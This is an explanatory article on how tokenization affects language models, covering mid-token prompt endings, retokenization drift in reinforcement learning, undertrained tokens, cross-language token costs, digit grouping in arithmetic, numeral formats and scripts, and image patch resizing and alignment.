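Models are much better at reading text that is split into tokens in unusual places than at continuing text that ends at such a split. The problem usually arises when a prompt stops in the middle of what would normally be a single token. In *Are you going to finish that?*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this with the prompt "natural language processin". The obvious next letter is "g", but Llama 3.2 1B gives it a probability of only 0.002.

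The tokenizer splits the unfinished word "processin" into "process" and "in". In training, the model always received "processing" as one token, so whenever it saw "process" followed by "in", the next letter was something other than "g". The model learned this pattern accurately, but here it leads to the wrong answer. The model assigns the phrase a probability about 30 million times lower when it is split this way than in its canonical form, although the text is identical.

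English prompts rarely end partway through a token if the last word is complete. Tokens normally include the space before a word and not the one after it, so the end of a word is also the end of a token. This is why prompting guides advise against ending with a space. Chinese has no spaces between words, so its tokens can extend across word boundaries. For example, 是一个 ("is a") is a single token in some vocabularies, and a prompt that ends after 是 ("is") stops partway through it. In the seven tokenizers that Xu and colleagues checked, between 14% and 25% of Chinese word boundaries fell inside a token. For German, which joins words into long compounds, the range was 3% to 38%. The problem is worse in code because tokenizers merge runs of punctuation. With six of the seven tokenizers, at least half of the possible stopping points after a punctuation mark were inside a token.

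To measure the effect, Xu and colleagues gave models a sentence or piece of code to repeat, along with a partial copy to continue. In one version, the partial copy stopped at the end of a word or punctuation mark, but partway through a token. In the other, they cut it back to the previous token boundary. Accuracy was 61 to 96 percentage points lower in the first version, depending on the model and the material. They also report results for two remedies on Qwen3-32B.

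| Where the prompt ended | Chinese | German | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| At a token boundary | 94% | 89% | 88% |
| Partway through a token | 15% | 16% | 5% |
| Partway through, with token healing | 99% | 83% | 94% |
| Partway through, with ByteSampler | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Token healing removes the last token of the prompt and makes the model begin its output with that token's characters. It fails when removing one token isn't enough. ByteSampler instead considers all valid token sequences that cover the prompt, including those whose last token extends beyond it, and lets the model choose among them. It needed about one extra run of the model per prompt.

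Larger models did no better than small ones, and sometimes worse. Xu and colleagues suggest that a larger model learns the tokenizer's patterns more thoroughly and so gives "g" a lower probability of coming next. The test used only prompts that end inside a token, so the scores don't measure how often users get bad results. Chat products mostly avoid the problem because a special marker separates the user's message from the response. The problem matters more for tools that complete code as someone types, because the text can stop at any character.

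### Re-encoding text during training

Alternative segmentations can also enter a model's training by accident. In reinforcement learning, a model writes responses to a set of tasks, software scores them, and a training program adjusts the model to make the tokens in high-scoring responses more likely. The program therefore needs the exact tokens the model generated. As vLLM's *No More Retokenization Drift* explains, many agents (systems in which a model works through a task in several steps, using tools) call the model through an interface that historically returned only text. The training program has to turn that text back into tokens, and the result can differ from the original. If the model generated "HAVING" as "H" and "AVING", the tokenizer may return "HAV" and "ING", and the program then trains the model on those two tokens instead of the ones it generated.

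Dong and Qin (2026), in *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?*, measured what this does to a single training update, the change made to a model's parameters after one batch of responses. They computed the update from the original tokens, then again after splitting some of those tokens in two without changing the text. For comparison, they also computed the update from a completely different batch. Their measure is the ratio

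R = (distance between the original and split updates) / (distance between updates from two different batches)

with each distance divided by the average size of the two updates. R = 1 means that changing the cuts matters as much as changing the data. With Qwen2.5-0.5B learning three-digit addition, splitting about one token in 25 gave R = 0.556. Splitting a third of the tokens gave 0.945. The shifts also tended to point in the same direction from batch to batch, so they might add up over a training run and not cancel out, though Dong and Qin measured this only at individual points in training.

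One might hope to correct the update by giving the re-encoded tokens different weights. Dong and Qin prove that this can't work in general for a simplified model that keeps a separate table of probabilities for each way of cutting the text. Suppose the only possible texts are "aa", "ab", "ba" and "bb", and the model has just written "ab" and earned a reward. If each text is one token, making "ab" more likely lowers the scores of the other three by different amounts, so the balance between "ba" and "bb" changes:

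Δ log [P(ba) / P(bb)] = λ × [P(bb) − P(ba)]

where λ is the size of the step. If each letter is a token, the update adjusts the first letter and the letter that follows "a". It never touches the choice of letter after "b", so the balance between "ba" and "bb" stays exactly as it was. No choice of weights makes the two updates agree unless "ba" and "bb" were equally likely to begin with. Real neural networks share parameters between these choices, so the proof doesn't apply to them directly.

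The effect is probably small in practice, because few tokens change. When Dong and Qin decoded and re-encoded the responses of four models, up to 5.2% of responses changed, but never more than 0.08% of all tokens. Their experiments on updates changed at least 3% of tokens. They also trained a model on maths problems with 10% of the tokens split, over a hundred times the highest rate they found in real responses. Training on the original tokens gave better results in 14 of 18 pairs of runs. The average gain was 1.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.2 to 3.8, so it could be zero. Changing the order of the training data affected final accuracy far more, with a standard deviation of 9.9 points between paired runs.

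In some pipelines the text itself changes, which is a larger problem that is easy to confuse with this one. LMSYS's *No Token Left Behind* (2026) gives the example of an agent that writes a command without spaces after the colons and commas. The software reads the command, stores it as structured data, and writes it out again with spaces. Other software deletes the model's earlier reasoning from the conversation. In both cases, the model then trains on a context that differs from the one it responded to. He and Xie report that training of a Qwen3-8B maths agent collapsed within 50 steps when they did not preserve the original tokens. Their test doesn't separate the effect of altered text from that of altered token boundaries, but altered text seems the likelier cause because the boundaries rarely change.

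Keeping the original token IDs from start to finish solves both problems. vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, can now return the IDs along with the text. *ProRL Agent* (2026) describes a training system that stores them throughout and tokenizes only new messages, such as tool results. LMSYS's system, Miles, does the same, then checks its records by retokenizing the conversation. The check compares the decoded text and ignores differences in token boundaries, since the records already contain the tokens the model chose.

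### Undertrained tokens

In all these cases, well-trained tokens appear in an unfamiliar order. Undertrained tokens are themselves unfamiliar to the model because they rarely appeared in its training text. Pawar and colleagues point out that developers often build the vocabulary from a different and much smaller collection of text than the one they train the model on. A string that is common in the smaller collection gets its own token. If the developers then filter that string out of the training text, the token stays in the vocabulary, but training barely changes its embedding.

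The best-known case is " SolidGoldMagikarp", a Reddit username that became a token in GPT-2's vocabulary. OpenAI reused the vocabulary for GPT-3, and in early 2023 Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins found that GPT-3 models could not repeat the name when asked. The models would have had no trouble with its individual pieces, which were ordinary English.

BPE can also leave tokens unused even when the corpus stays the same. If the algorithm in the earlier toy example continues until there are no pairs left to merge, it creates "hug", "pug" and "hugs" as well as "ug". Every "ug" in the text is now part of a longer token, so the tokenizer never uses the "ug" token. That token was only needed to build the longer ones, but it stays in the vocabulary.

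Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, developed a way to find undertrained tokens from the model's parameters, without access to its training data. It relies on the output embeddings, a second table that the model uses to score every token as a possible next one. (Some models use one table for both input and output.) After each prediction in training, the row for token j changes in proportion to

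−(pⱼ − yⱼ) × h

where pⱼ is the probability the model gave the token, yⱼ is 1 if the token really came next and 0 if it did not, and h is the hidden state. For a token that never comes next, yⱼ is always 0. Every update pushes its row away from the current hidden state, and nothing ever pulls it back. All unused tokens get nearly the same series of pushes, so their rows end up pointing in similar directions.

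The method has three steps:

1. Find some tokens that the training text can't have contained, such as reserved entries that the developers never assigned, and average their output embeddings.
2. Rank the rest of the vocabulary by how close each token's embedding is to that average. For models with separate tables, an unusually small input embedding is another sign, because training tends to shrink values that it never uses.
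3. Ask the model to repeat the highest-ranked tokens, and count those to which it gives almost no probability.

The last step is necessary because closeness to the average is only an indication that a token is undertrained. Land and Bartolo typically confirmed between 0.1% and 1% of a vocabulary as undertrained, or 100 to 1,000 tokens in a vocabulary of 100,000.

Pawar and colleagues based another of their penalties on the same measurement, averaging the similarity between the pieces of a split word and the unused tokens, for models from the Phi, Mistral, Qwen and Llama families. The penalty predicted errors in 10 or 11 of the 28 combinations, depending on how they combined the words' scores, which is no better than counting split words. This isn't surprising, because tokenizers mostly split ordinary words into common pieces, and a token that is rare in training text will also be rare in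 most test questions. The result is little evidence of what happens when an undertrained token does appear.

The check requires access to the embeddings, so outsiders can run it on open models but not on most commercial ones. Developers could run it on any of their own models. In January 2026, Alqahtani and colleagues still listed undertrained embeddings among the problems that tokenizer evaluations overlook, and recommended routine checks for abnormal tokens. Retokenization can confirm that a failure comes from the token and not from the content, by showing that the model can handle the same string when it is split into smaller, familiar pieces.

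### Languages that need more tokens

The text used to build a vocabulary also determines how efficiently the vocabulary encodes each language. Common English words get their own tokens, while a language with little text in the collection gets few merges, so the tokenizer splits its words into short pieces or single bytes. Petrov and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages*, compared translations of the same sentences and found that some languages needed up to 15 times as many tokens as others.

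Amharic shows how such a gap arises. Each character of its script takes three bytes, and so three tokens if the tokenizer has no merges for it, while English averages at least four characters per token. Amharic then needs at least 12 times as many tokens per character, though the gap between translated sentences is smaller because each Amharic character stands for a whole syllable. Reading bytes directly wouldn't remove the gap, because scripts also differ in how many bytes they need. Petrov and colleagues found that byte-level input lengths still differed by more than a factor of four for some pairs of languages.

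Companies usually charge for their models by the token, so speakers of these languages pay more for the same content. Their documents also much sooner fill the model's context window, which is the maximum number of tokens it can take in at once. The effect on accuracy is harder to predict. Zheng and colleagues found that English questions became harder for models as the pieces got smaller, but those pieces were unfamiliar to the models. For Amharic, small pieces are the canonical segmentation. Small pieces can also help, as with the nearly perfect scores on Amharic spelling tasks.

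## How numbers are split, punctuated and written

A model can often recognise a word even when it is split in an unusual place. Numbers are harder, because the value of a digit depends on how many digits follow it. The 9 in 9876543 stands for nine million because six digits come after it, and the model has to work this out from tokens that may each hold one, two or three digits.

GPT-3's tokenizer applied BPE to numbers as it did to words. *Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024) shows that the tokenizer had tokens for only some three-digit numbers, with no clear pattern, and split four-digit numbers in different places. Most later tokenizers follow a fixed rule. Those of Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5 give every digit its own token, while OpenAI's have used groups of up to three digits since GPT-3.5.

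### Groups that don't line up

OpenAI's tokenizers form these groups from the left, so any shorter group comes last. In the sum 9876543 + 1234567 = 11111110, the tokenizer splits the inputs into 987|654|3 and 123|456|7, and the answer into 111|111|10. Because the answer has one more digit than the inputs, its groups stand for different place values. Commas fix this by making the groups start from the right.

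| Number | First group | Second group | Third group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9876543 | 987 × 10,000 | 654 × 10 | 3 × 1 |
| 1234567 | 123 × 10,000 | 456 × 10 | 7 × 1 |
| 11111110 | 111 × 100,000 | 111 × 100 | 10 × 1 |
| 9,876,543 | 9 × 1,000,000 | 876 × 1,000 | 543 × 1 |
| 1,234,567 | 1 × 1,000,000 | 234 × 1,000 | 567 × 1 |
| 11,111,110 | 11 × 1,000,000 | 111 × 1,000 | 110 × 1 |

With commas, 9,876,543 + 1,234,567 can be added group by group from the right. 543 + 567 is 1110, which gives 110 and a carry of 1. Then 876 + 234 + 1 is 1111, which gives 111 and another carry, and 9 + 1 + 1 is 11. Without commas, the first groups are 987 and 123, which add up to 1110, or 1111 with the carry from the next column. The first token of the answer holds only three of those four digits, so the fourth starts the second token, followed by two digits from the next pair of input groups.

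This analysis comes from Singh and Strouse, who tested it on 90 sums of seven- to nine-digit numbers, giving the models eight worked examples before each sum. Adding commas to the numbers raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.6% to 97.8% and GPT-4's from 84.4% to 98.9%.

Commas seem to help because of where they make the groups of digits begin and end. GPT-3.5 did about as well with spaces, full stops, dollar signs or hashes in the same places (8#302#080), which suggests that the benefit doesn't come from commas being a common way to write large numbers. Singh and Strouse also tested whether the extra tokens help by giving the model more steps in which to compute. They placed separators after every third digit from the left, and added spaces around the plus and equals signs. Neither change helped.

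The errors fit this explanation closely. On a larger set of 1,300 sums without commas, GPT-3.5 got about 94% right when the answer was as long as one of the inputs, but 8.25% when it was longer than both. In almost all of those failures, the first three digits were correct and the fourth, where the second token begins, was wrong. The number of carries made no clear difference. GPT-3.5 also did well with inputs of seven and eight digits, whose groups don't match each other, as long as the answer was as long as one of them.

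Buckley (2024), in *Right to Left Integer Tokenization*, repeated the experiment with 300 sums per model. Adding commas raised accuracy from 68% to 98% for Llama 3 70B, from 92% to 100% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, and from 94% to 98.3% for GPT-4o. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 100% without commas. To find out how Claude 3 models group digits, Buckley asked them to copy "1000" and limited the number of output tokens. The output was "1" with a limit of two tokens and "1000" with a limit of three. One token seems to precede any number, so the number itself was split as 1|000, from the right.

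Buckley expected all future models to adopt this rule, but GPT-5 still groups digits from the left. Anthropic may have returned to grouping from the left. In the earlier example, Claude Fable 5.1 appeared to split 3333 that way, although its token count would also fit 3|333.

### Reading the problem and writing the answer

Singh and Strouse tried to separate the effect of grouping digits in the numbers a model reads from its effect in the number it writes. When their examples showed GPT-3.5 how to repeat an ungrouped problem with commas and then solve it, the model did nearly as well as when the problem already had commas. It improved less when the examples had commas only in the answers. So GPT-3.5 could convert between the two forms, but it had to write out the converted problem to get most of the benefit.

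Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, argue that how the answer is split into tokens matters more than how the input is split. A model that writes 578 as one token must work out all three digits in a single pass. If it writes one digit at a time, it can work out the later digits when it reaches them, and training also corrects each digit separately.

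To test this, they trained small models from scratch on three-digit addition, with the inputs and the answer written either as whole numbers or as single digits. They reversed the order of the digits so that each one depended only on columns the model had already reached. The table gives average accuracy for the five best versions of each model.

| Inputs | Answer in single digits | Answer as one token |
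|---|---|---|
| Single digits | 100% | 98.9% |
| Whole numbers | 98.6% | 85.3% |

Baeumel and colleagues conclude that the input format makes little difference. Their training curves support this, since models with the same output format learned at a similar pace. Their accuracy figures support it less well, since splitting the inputs into digits raised accuracy by more than 13 points among models that wrote the answer as one token. Together with the GPT-3.5 results, this suggests that both input and output formats matter.

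Just before the answer began, a simple classifier could recover all three digits from the internal values of models that wrote the answer as one token, but only the first digit from those of models that wrote digits separately. Delaying the later digits is risky in normal digit order, because changing the last digit of an input can change the first digit of the answer. For example, 444 + 555 is 999, but 445 + 555 is 1000. When Baeumel and colleagues repeated the experiment in normal order, the models that wrote single digits represented some later digits in advance, though incompletely.

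Researchers rarely account for any of this when they compare models. Baeumel and colleagues surveyed 120 papers on numerical reasoning from 2024 and 2025. Of these, 11 reported how the models they tested split numbers, and another 83 compared models that split numbers differently without mentioning the difference.

### Sums of up to 100 digits

In *AI-rithmetic* (February 2026), Bie, Dick and colleagues at Google tested whether newer models still had trouble with addition. They generated 100 problems at each length from 1 to 100 digits, with both inputs the same length, and asked for just the answer. Every model they tested without code became much less accurate as the numbers got longer, and most made some errors at 20 digits.

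Two kinds of mistake account for most of the wrong answers. In one, a misalignment error, the model adds the numbers as if one had shifted sideways. The correct sum of 555555 and 123456 is 679011, but moving the first number one place to the left gives 5555550 + 123456 = 5679006. Bie and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned if at least its first six digits matched such a shifted sum. They estimated that a random answer would pass this test about 0.002% of the time.

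The other kind is a close carry error, in which the model carries from a column that adds up to 9, or fails to carry from one that adds up to 10. For example, it might give 69 for 25 + 34, or 50 for 26 + 34.

| Model | Digits per token | Errors explained by misalignment or close carries |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 92.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | up to 3 | 87.9% |
| GPT-4o | up to 3 | 77.5% |
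| GPT-5 | up to 3 | 62.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 | 60.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1 | 55.6% |

Most of Claude Opus 4.1's errors were close carries, while misalignment was more common for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When models misaligned numbers, the size of the shift often matched the tokenizer. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o most often shifted a number by three places, while the Gemini and Gemma models most often shifted it by one.

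GPT-5 was also more accurate when the number of digits in each input was a multiple of three, a pattern that a ten-point moving average smooths away. Every input token then holds exactly three digits, whereas at other lengths the last token holds one or two, which apparently makes it harder for the model to keep track of position. These short tokens seem to cause errors beyond the problem Singh and Strouse identified, in which the answer is longer than the inputs. Two random numbers of the same length have a sum one digit longer about 60% of the time, whatever that length is, so longer answers alone would not make accuracy rise at every third length.

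Single-digit tokens can't form uneven groups, but the models that used them made more misalignment errors overall. One possible reason is that a 60-digit number takes 60 tokens instead of 20, which leaves more positions to lose track of. The models also differ in size and training, so the comparison can't show which tokenizer is better. *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings* (Kreitner, Hager and colleagues, 2025) reports a more controlled comparison of small models trained from scratch on the same tasks. Single digits consistently beat groups of up to three in that comparison, though the numbers had at most 15 significant digits.

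Close carry errors have less to do with tokens. Bie and colleagues found that they look largely like independent accidents, as if the model had the same small chance p of failing at each close carry. The chance of getting through n of them is then

(1 − p)ⁿ

About a fifth of the columns in a random sum are close carries, so a 75-digit problem has around 15. If p, the chance of getting one wrong, were 1%, the model would get all 15 right 86% of the time. Some models did better than this on the last few digits.

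*The Shape of Addition* (2026) examines a model adding three numbers at a time. A classifier trained on the model's internal values recovered the correct sum of a column, before any carry, in 89% of cases, compared with about 4% for guessing. This suggests that the model usually adds the digits in a column correctly and that its errors come from the carry into that column.

More recent models still do worse on long numbers. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (Ni, 2026) tested three of them on Number Cookbook, a benchmark that covers arithmetic, comparison, format conversion and access to single digits.

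| Model | Shorter numbers | Longer numbers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 76.6% | 40.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.2% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 3, minimal reasoning | 92.5% | 63.4% |
| Gemini 3, high reasoning | 86.4% | 85.0% |

Reasoning nearly closed the gap for Gemini 3, but it used 21 times as many tokens and made the model slightly worse on shorter numbers. Ni attributes some of the differences between models to their tokenizers. That may be right, but the test doesn't compare different tokenizations of the same number, so it can't measure how much of the loss comes from encoding. All three models have since been replaced by newer ones, which the studies of digit grouping don't cover.

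### Commas, points and spaces

In a whole number, a digit's value depends on how many digits follow it, but after a decimal point it depends on how many digits separate it from the point. This may explain a well-known error, the answer that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. A tokenizer that groups digits often splits 9.11 into 9, a point and 11, and 9.9 into 9, a point and 9. Ni attributes the error to the model comparing 11 with 9. The error is probably rare in leading models by now. Kreitner and colleagues tested eight of them, and almost all were perfect at sorting numbers and at picking the largest or smallest.

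Punctuation still causes trouble when it departs from American usage. In *1,729 vs. १७२९*, Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) wrote the same 336 arithmetic problems in six number formats. Their main analysis covers Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B. The models had to answer without written reasoning or tools.

When an answer in any format counted as correct, most of the models handled all six formats fairly well. The exception was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which did badly whenever the numbers had separators. Accuracy fell further when the answer had to use the same format as the question.

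Reddy and colleagues estimated the effect of each format with logistic regression, a method that separates the influence of several factors on the chance of a correct answer. Its coefficients are differences in log-odds, where the odds are p / (1 − p) for a probability p. The coefficient for swapping the comma and the period, as much of Europe and Latin America does, is −2.259. Since

e^(−2.259) ≈ 0.10,

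the odds of a correct answer are about a tenth as large as in the American format. For a model that gets 90% of the American versions right, that would mean a score of about 48%.

| Format | Example | Coefficient | Odds relative to the American format |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 922,436.38 | 0 | 1 |
| Comma and period swapped | 922.436,38 | −2.259 | 0.10 |
| Thin space, decimal comma | 922 436,38 | −1.460 | 0.23 |
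| Indian grouping | 9,22,436.38 | −1.342 | 0.26 |
| Apostrophe, decimal comma | 922'436,38 | −1.278 | 0.28 |
| Thin space, decimal point | 922 436.38 | −0.991 | 0.37 |

One reason for the worst result is that the swapped format is ambiguous. 4.359 means about four thousand in one convention and just over four in the other, so the model has to infer the convention from the other number in the problem. Digit grouping can't explain the result, because GPT-4o's tokenizer cuts 922.436,38 in the same places as 922,436.38, and only the two punctuation tokens change places. Rarity doesn't explain it well either, since the swapped format is about three times as common in samples of training text as the one with apostrophes. However, Reddy and colleagues point out that many of the digit groups separated by periods in those samples are internet addresses, which aren't used in arithmetic.

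Requiring the answer to use the question's format cut the odds of a correct answer to 0.45 times those with a prompt that accepted any format. Telling the model which separators the question used raised the odds to 0.93 times that baseline. With two worked examples they rose to 5.4 times the baseline, so most of the failures were not due to an inability to do the arithmetic.

### Other numeral scripts

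Reddy and colleagues also rewrote the 336 problems in 20 other numeral scripts. In Devanagari, the script used for Hindi, 1729 is १७२९. Accuracy fell by an average of about 66 to 87%, depending on the model. Multilingual maths benchmarks such as MGSM don't measure this loss because they translate the words but keep the familiar digits.

The models could read most of these scripts. When asked only to convert a number into familiar digits, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 92% of the time on average, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro 89%, and Llama 3.3 77%. They failed mostly when they had to read the digits, do the arithmetic and write the result in the same script without writing out any intermediate steps. This is similar to counting the letters in a word without first spelling it out. Because the answer had to be in the original script, some of the drop in accuracy may come from writing the digits rather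 than from reading or adding them.

Scripts that need more tokens per digit had lower accuracy, but the extra tokens explained a fairly small part of the effect. In the regression, one extra token per digit reduced the odds of a correct answer by about 18%. After accounting for that, the odds for Perso-Arabic digits were still only about a quarter of those for familiar digits, and the odds for Chinese were about a thirty-fifth. The Chinese problems also used words for hundreds, thousands and ten thousands, so they changed more than the shapes of the digits. Since digits in these scripts are much rarer in training text, unfamiliarity probably matters more than the number of tokens. The regression leaves out Gemini 2.5 Pro and five scripts because they had too few correct answers.

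Naming the script in the prompt did not help, but writing the whole question in a language that uses the script did. Adding a table that matched each of the script's digits to a familiar one helped most. Reddy and colleagues say such prompts can greatly narrow the gap, though the average effect in their regression was more modest, with the table raising the odds by a factor of about 1.8.

### Changing how numbers are encoded

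The simplest change is to group digits from the right, which Buckley suggests developers could do without retraining a model. The experiments with commas support the idea, but a comma also adds a token that marks the boundary, which a different grouping rule alone would not do.

Even with grouping, the group 234 can stand for 234 or 234,000. Chetverina (2026), in *A Triadic Suffix Tokenization Scheme for Numerical Reasoning*, proposes adding a marker to each group, so that 1234567 becomes 1m 234k 567. The scheme would also pad decimals with zeros to a multiple of three digits and mark each group. The fractional parts of 9.11 and 9.9 would then be 110 and 900, which are easy to compare, but 0.1 and 0.100 would look identical, even where the extra zeros record a measurement's precision. Chetverina reports no experiments. The closest evidence is for NumeroLogic, an earlier scheme that puts the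 number of digits in front of a number. According to Chetverina, it improved accuracy on sums of up to three digits.

A more radical option is to give each number a single token whose embedding software computes from its value. An early version, xVal, multiplies one learned embedding by the number itself, which limits the range and precision it can handle. Another, FoNE, represents a number x by a set of angles, like the hands of clocks running at different speeds. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, or in symbols

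F(x + y) = F(x) ⊙ F(y),

where F(x) is the encoding and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Multiplying x by y has no such shortcut. The model has to recover the digits from the angles, multiply them and encode the result again.

Kreitner and colleagues' own method, BitTokens, uses the 64 bits with which computers normally store a decimal number. One bit gives the sign, 11 give the exponent E, and 52 give a fraction f between 0 and 1:

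x = ±(1 + f) × 2^(E − 1023)

For 6.5, the fraction is 0.625 and E is 1025, since 1.625 × 2² = 6.5. Each bit becomes one entry in the embedding. To write a number, the model predicts all the bits at once. The models learned in practice even though training treats the bits separately, so a closer answer can have more wrong bits than a distant one. If the right answer is 7 (0111 in binary), a prediction of 8 (1000) gets all four bits wrong, while a prediction of 3 (0011) gets only one wrong.

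Small language models trained from scratch with BitTokens were nearly perfect at comparison, addition, multiplication and division. Those trained with FoNE learned to add but struggled with multiplication and division, and those trained with xVal did poorly throughout. None of the methods did well on powers or standard deviations. Ordinary digit tokens worked better than any of the single-token methods for calculating a mean. Kreitner and colleagues suggest that writing an answer over several tokens lets the model work it out in stages, which fits Baeumel and colleagues' account of why long tokens are hard to produce.

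Nobody has yet shown that BitTokens works in a large model. Ni notes that changes to tokenizers and embeddings mostly have to happen before training, so people using existing models have to rely on further training on numerical examples, better prompts, and tools.

### Calculators and code

Written reasoning helps with arithmetic but uses many tokens. The eight leading models in Kreitner and colleagues' tests could add numbers of up to 15 significant digits almost perfectly. None of them did well on multiplication, division, powers or standard deviations without much reasoning. More reasoning improved their results, but a single calculation could then take between 5,000 and 30,000 tokens.

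Running code takes less computation and is more reliable. Bie and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro with the ability to run short Python programs, and it was the only system whose accuracy didn't fall substantially as the numbers grew longer. It still made mistakes, either because it didn't use the tool or because it copied the result incorrectly. The surrounding software can easily prevent the first problem by always sending calculations to a calculator. It can also insert the calculator's output directly into the answer, which avoids copying errors because the model no longer has to reproduce the result token by token.

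A calculator also depends on the model to enter the right numbers. If a German invoice lists 4.359 euros and the model reads this as a little over four, the calculator will add correctly but return a total thousands of euros too low.

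## Image patches, resizing and fine visual detail

When software shrinks a photo 4,000 pixels wide to 448, a detail nine pixels wide ends up about one pixel wide:

9 × 448 / 4,000 ≈ 1.0

The height shrinks as well, so each new pixel replaces about 80 of the original ones. A letter nine pixels wide can be legible, but shrinking it to one pixel leaves only a colour. The model can then only guess the letter from its surroundings, because the resized image no longer shows which letter was there.

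### Three ways to handle large images

Fixed resizing, as in LLaVA-1.5, takes the same amount of compute for every image, but larger originals lose more detail. Tiling, as in the InternVL models, preserves more detail, but an object that crosses the edge of a tile reaches the encoder in two pieces. Native-resolution processing, as in Qwen3-VL, keeps images close to their original dimensions where possible. With this method, doubling both sides of an image quadruples the number of patches, so most developers set an upper limit.

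The table applies these methods to a 4,000 by 3,000 pixel photo with a detail nine pixels wide. The figures for commercial models follow from OpenAI's published rules for developers and the *Vision* page of Anthropic's documentation.

| Model and setting | Size after resizing | Width of the detail | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 (fixed size) | 336 × 252, plus padding | 0.8 pixels | 576 |
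| GPT-6 Astra, low detail | 512 × 384 | 1.2 pixels | 231 |
| GPT-4o, high detail (tiles) | 1,024 × 768 | 2.3 pixels | 765 |
| Claude models before 4.7 | 1,269 × 952 | 2.9 pixels | 1,564 |
| GPT-6 Astra, high detail | about 1,830 × 1,370 | 4.1 pixels | about 3,000 |
| Claude 4.7 and later | 2,212 × 1,659 | 5.0 pixels | 4,740 |
| GPT-6 Astra, original detail | 4,000 × 3,000 | 9 pixels | 14,100 |

By default, GPT-6 Astra uses original detail, which keeps the whole photo but takes about 60 times as many tokens as low detail. Original detail still has a limit of 30,000 patches, so OpenAI's service rejects an image of 6,000 by 6,000 pixels, which needs 188 × 188 = 35,344 patches. At high detail, the service would shrink the same image to 1,600 by 1,600. Anthropic's service also shrinks most oversized images, but developers can set it to return an error instead, which at least shows them that detail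 would have been lost.

*Choosing the Optimal Image Input Detail Level in LLMs*, a post by OpenRouter, a company that sells access to many models, illustrates how much image size can affect scores. It used 1,730 questions from MMMU-Pro Vision, a test of college-level knowledge in which each question is part of the image. GPT-5.5 scored 79.0% at its default setting and 65.2% at the "low" setting, where images had to fit within 512 by 512 pixels. GPT-4.1 fell from 57.5% to 40.1%. Two Gemini models lost only two or three points, though "low" may not mean the same image size for Google's models. GPT-5.5 also wrote more reasoning at the low setting (1,180 tokens per question, up from 730), which raised the cost per question from 4.5 to 5.1 cents.

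Sending the relevant part of an image separately is a simple way to check whether resizing has removed detail. If the model misreads a detail in the whole photo but reads it correctly in a crop, the detail was probably too small after resizing. But cropping also removes the rest of the picture, so the model may do better just because it has less to search through.

### Patterns that line up with the patches

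Models can also have trouble with detail in images that have not been shrunk. In *Steal the Patch Size*, Hu, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) showed models square grids of 6 by 6 cells, with no lines between the cells and each cell randomly assigned one of eight colours. The prompt said that the image contained an N-by-N grid and asked for its size. The researchers varied the cell width, tested 200 images at each width, and repeated the whole experiment six times.

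People can answer at a glance whatever the width. The models' accuracy dropped sharply at regular intervals.

| Model | Cell widths where accuracy dropped, in pixels | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 and Claude 4.5 | 28, 42, 56, 70, 84 | 14 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 32, 48, 64, 80 | 16 |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | 48, 64, 80 | 16 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B (less regular) | 42, 56, 70, 84, 98 | 14 |

The two Qwen models, whose designs are public, use patches as wide as these intervals. To test whether the pattern was a coincidence, Hu and colleagues compared average accuracy at multiples of a given width with the average at all other widths, then shuffled the results and repeated the comparison. For GPT-4.1-mini, a gap as large as the one at multiples of 16 appeared in about one in 10,000 shuffles. The model's accuracy also dropped at regular intervals with 5-by-5 and 7-by-7 grids.

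When cells are 28 pixels wide and patches are 14 pixels wide, each cell covers exactly four patches, so every patch is a single flat colour and every boundary between cells runs between two patches. If the cells are 30 pixels wide, all five inner boundaries in each direction fall inside patches. Those patches contain two or more colours, so they show an edge directly.

Information about the boundaries remains when the image is divided into aligned patches, so Hu and colleagues' claim that alignment "erases" them is too strong. A red patch next to a blue one still differs from it, and the encoder also receives each patch's position. In the 28-pixel example, the image becomes a 12 by 12 table of colours, from which a short program could redraw the grid exactly. Two neighbouring cells sometimes have the same colour, but the chance that all six pairs along a boundary match is (1/8)⁶, or about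 1 in 262,000.

Alignment removes the contrast inside each patch. The encoder's first step works on one patch at a time, so it can respond to an edge within a patch but not to one between two patches. Later layers have to detect an edge between patches by comparing neighbouring embeddings. A model may do this badly, especially if it learned mostly from photographs, where few patches are perfectly flat. Information about the boundary would then still be present, but harder to use. Alignment seems to help with a different task. *Grid2Matrix* (2026) reports that the colours of cells are easier to recover from an encoder's output when each cell lies within one patch.

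Resampling could also explain the results for the Qwen models. Qwen3-VL rounds each side to a multiple of 32 pixels, which slightly blurs the edges in most images. A 6 by 6 grid avoids this only if six times the cell width is a multiple of 32, which happens exactly when the cell width is a multiple of 16. So the widths with low accuracy are also the only ones with perfectly sharp edges. But resampling can't explain the results for GPT-4.1-mini, because OpenAI's rules leave small images at their original size and let the last patches extend beyond the edge. Alignment is therefore the better explanation. Moving the same grid a few pixels across a larger canvas would test it more directly, because accuracy should recover if alignment is the cause.

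OpenAI describes its patches as 32 pixels wide and Anthropic describes its as 28, twice the intervals in the table. These figures are compatible with the table if the models encode smaller patches and then merge each 2 by 2 block, as Qwen3-VL does. The drops at 42 and 70 pixels, which are not multiples of 28, suggest that the difficulty arises before merging.

There is little evidence on newer models. In *GPT-5.2*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reported that GPT-5.2 described a checkerboard aligned with its patches as completely black, while GPT-5.1 recognised it. OpenAI's documentation does list GPT-5.1 as using tiles and GPT-5.2 as using patches, but the user's report covers only one picture and apparently one attempt.

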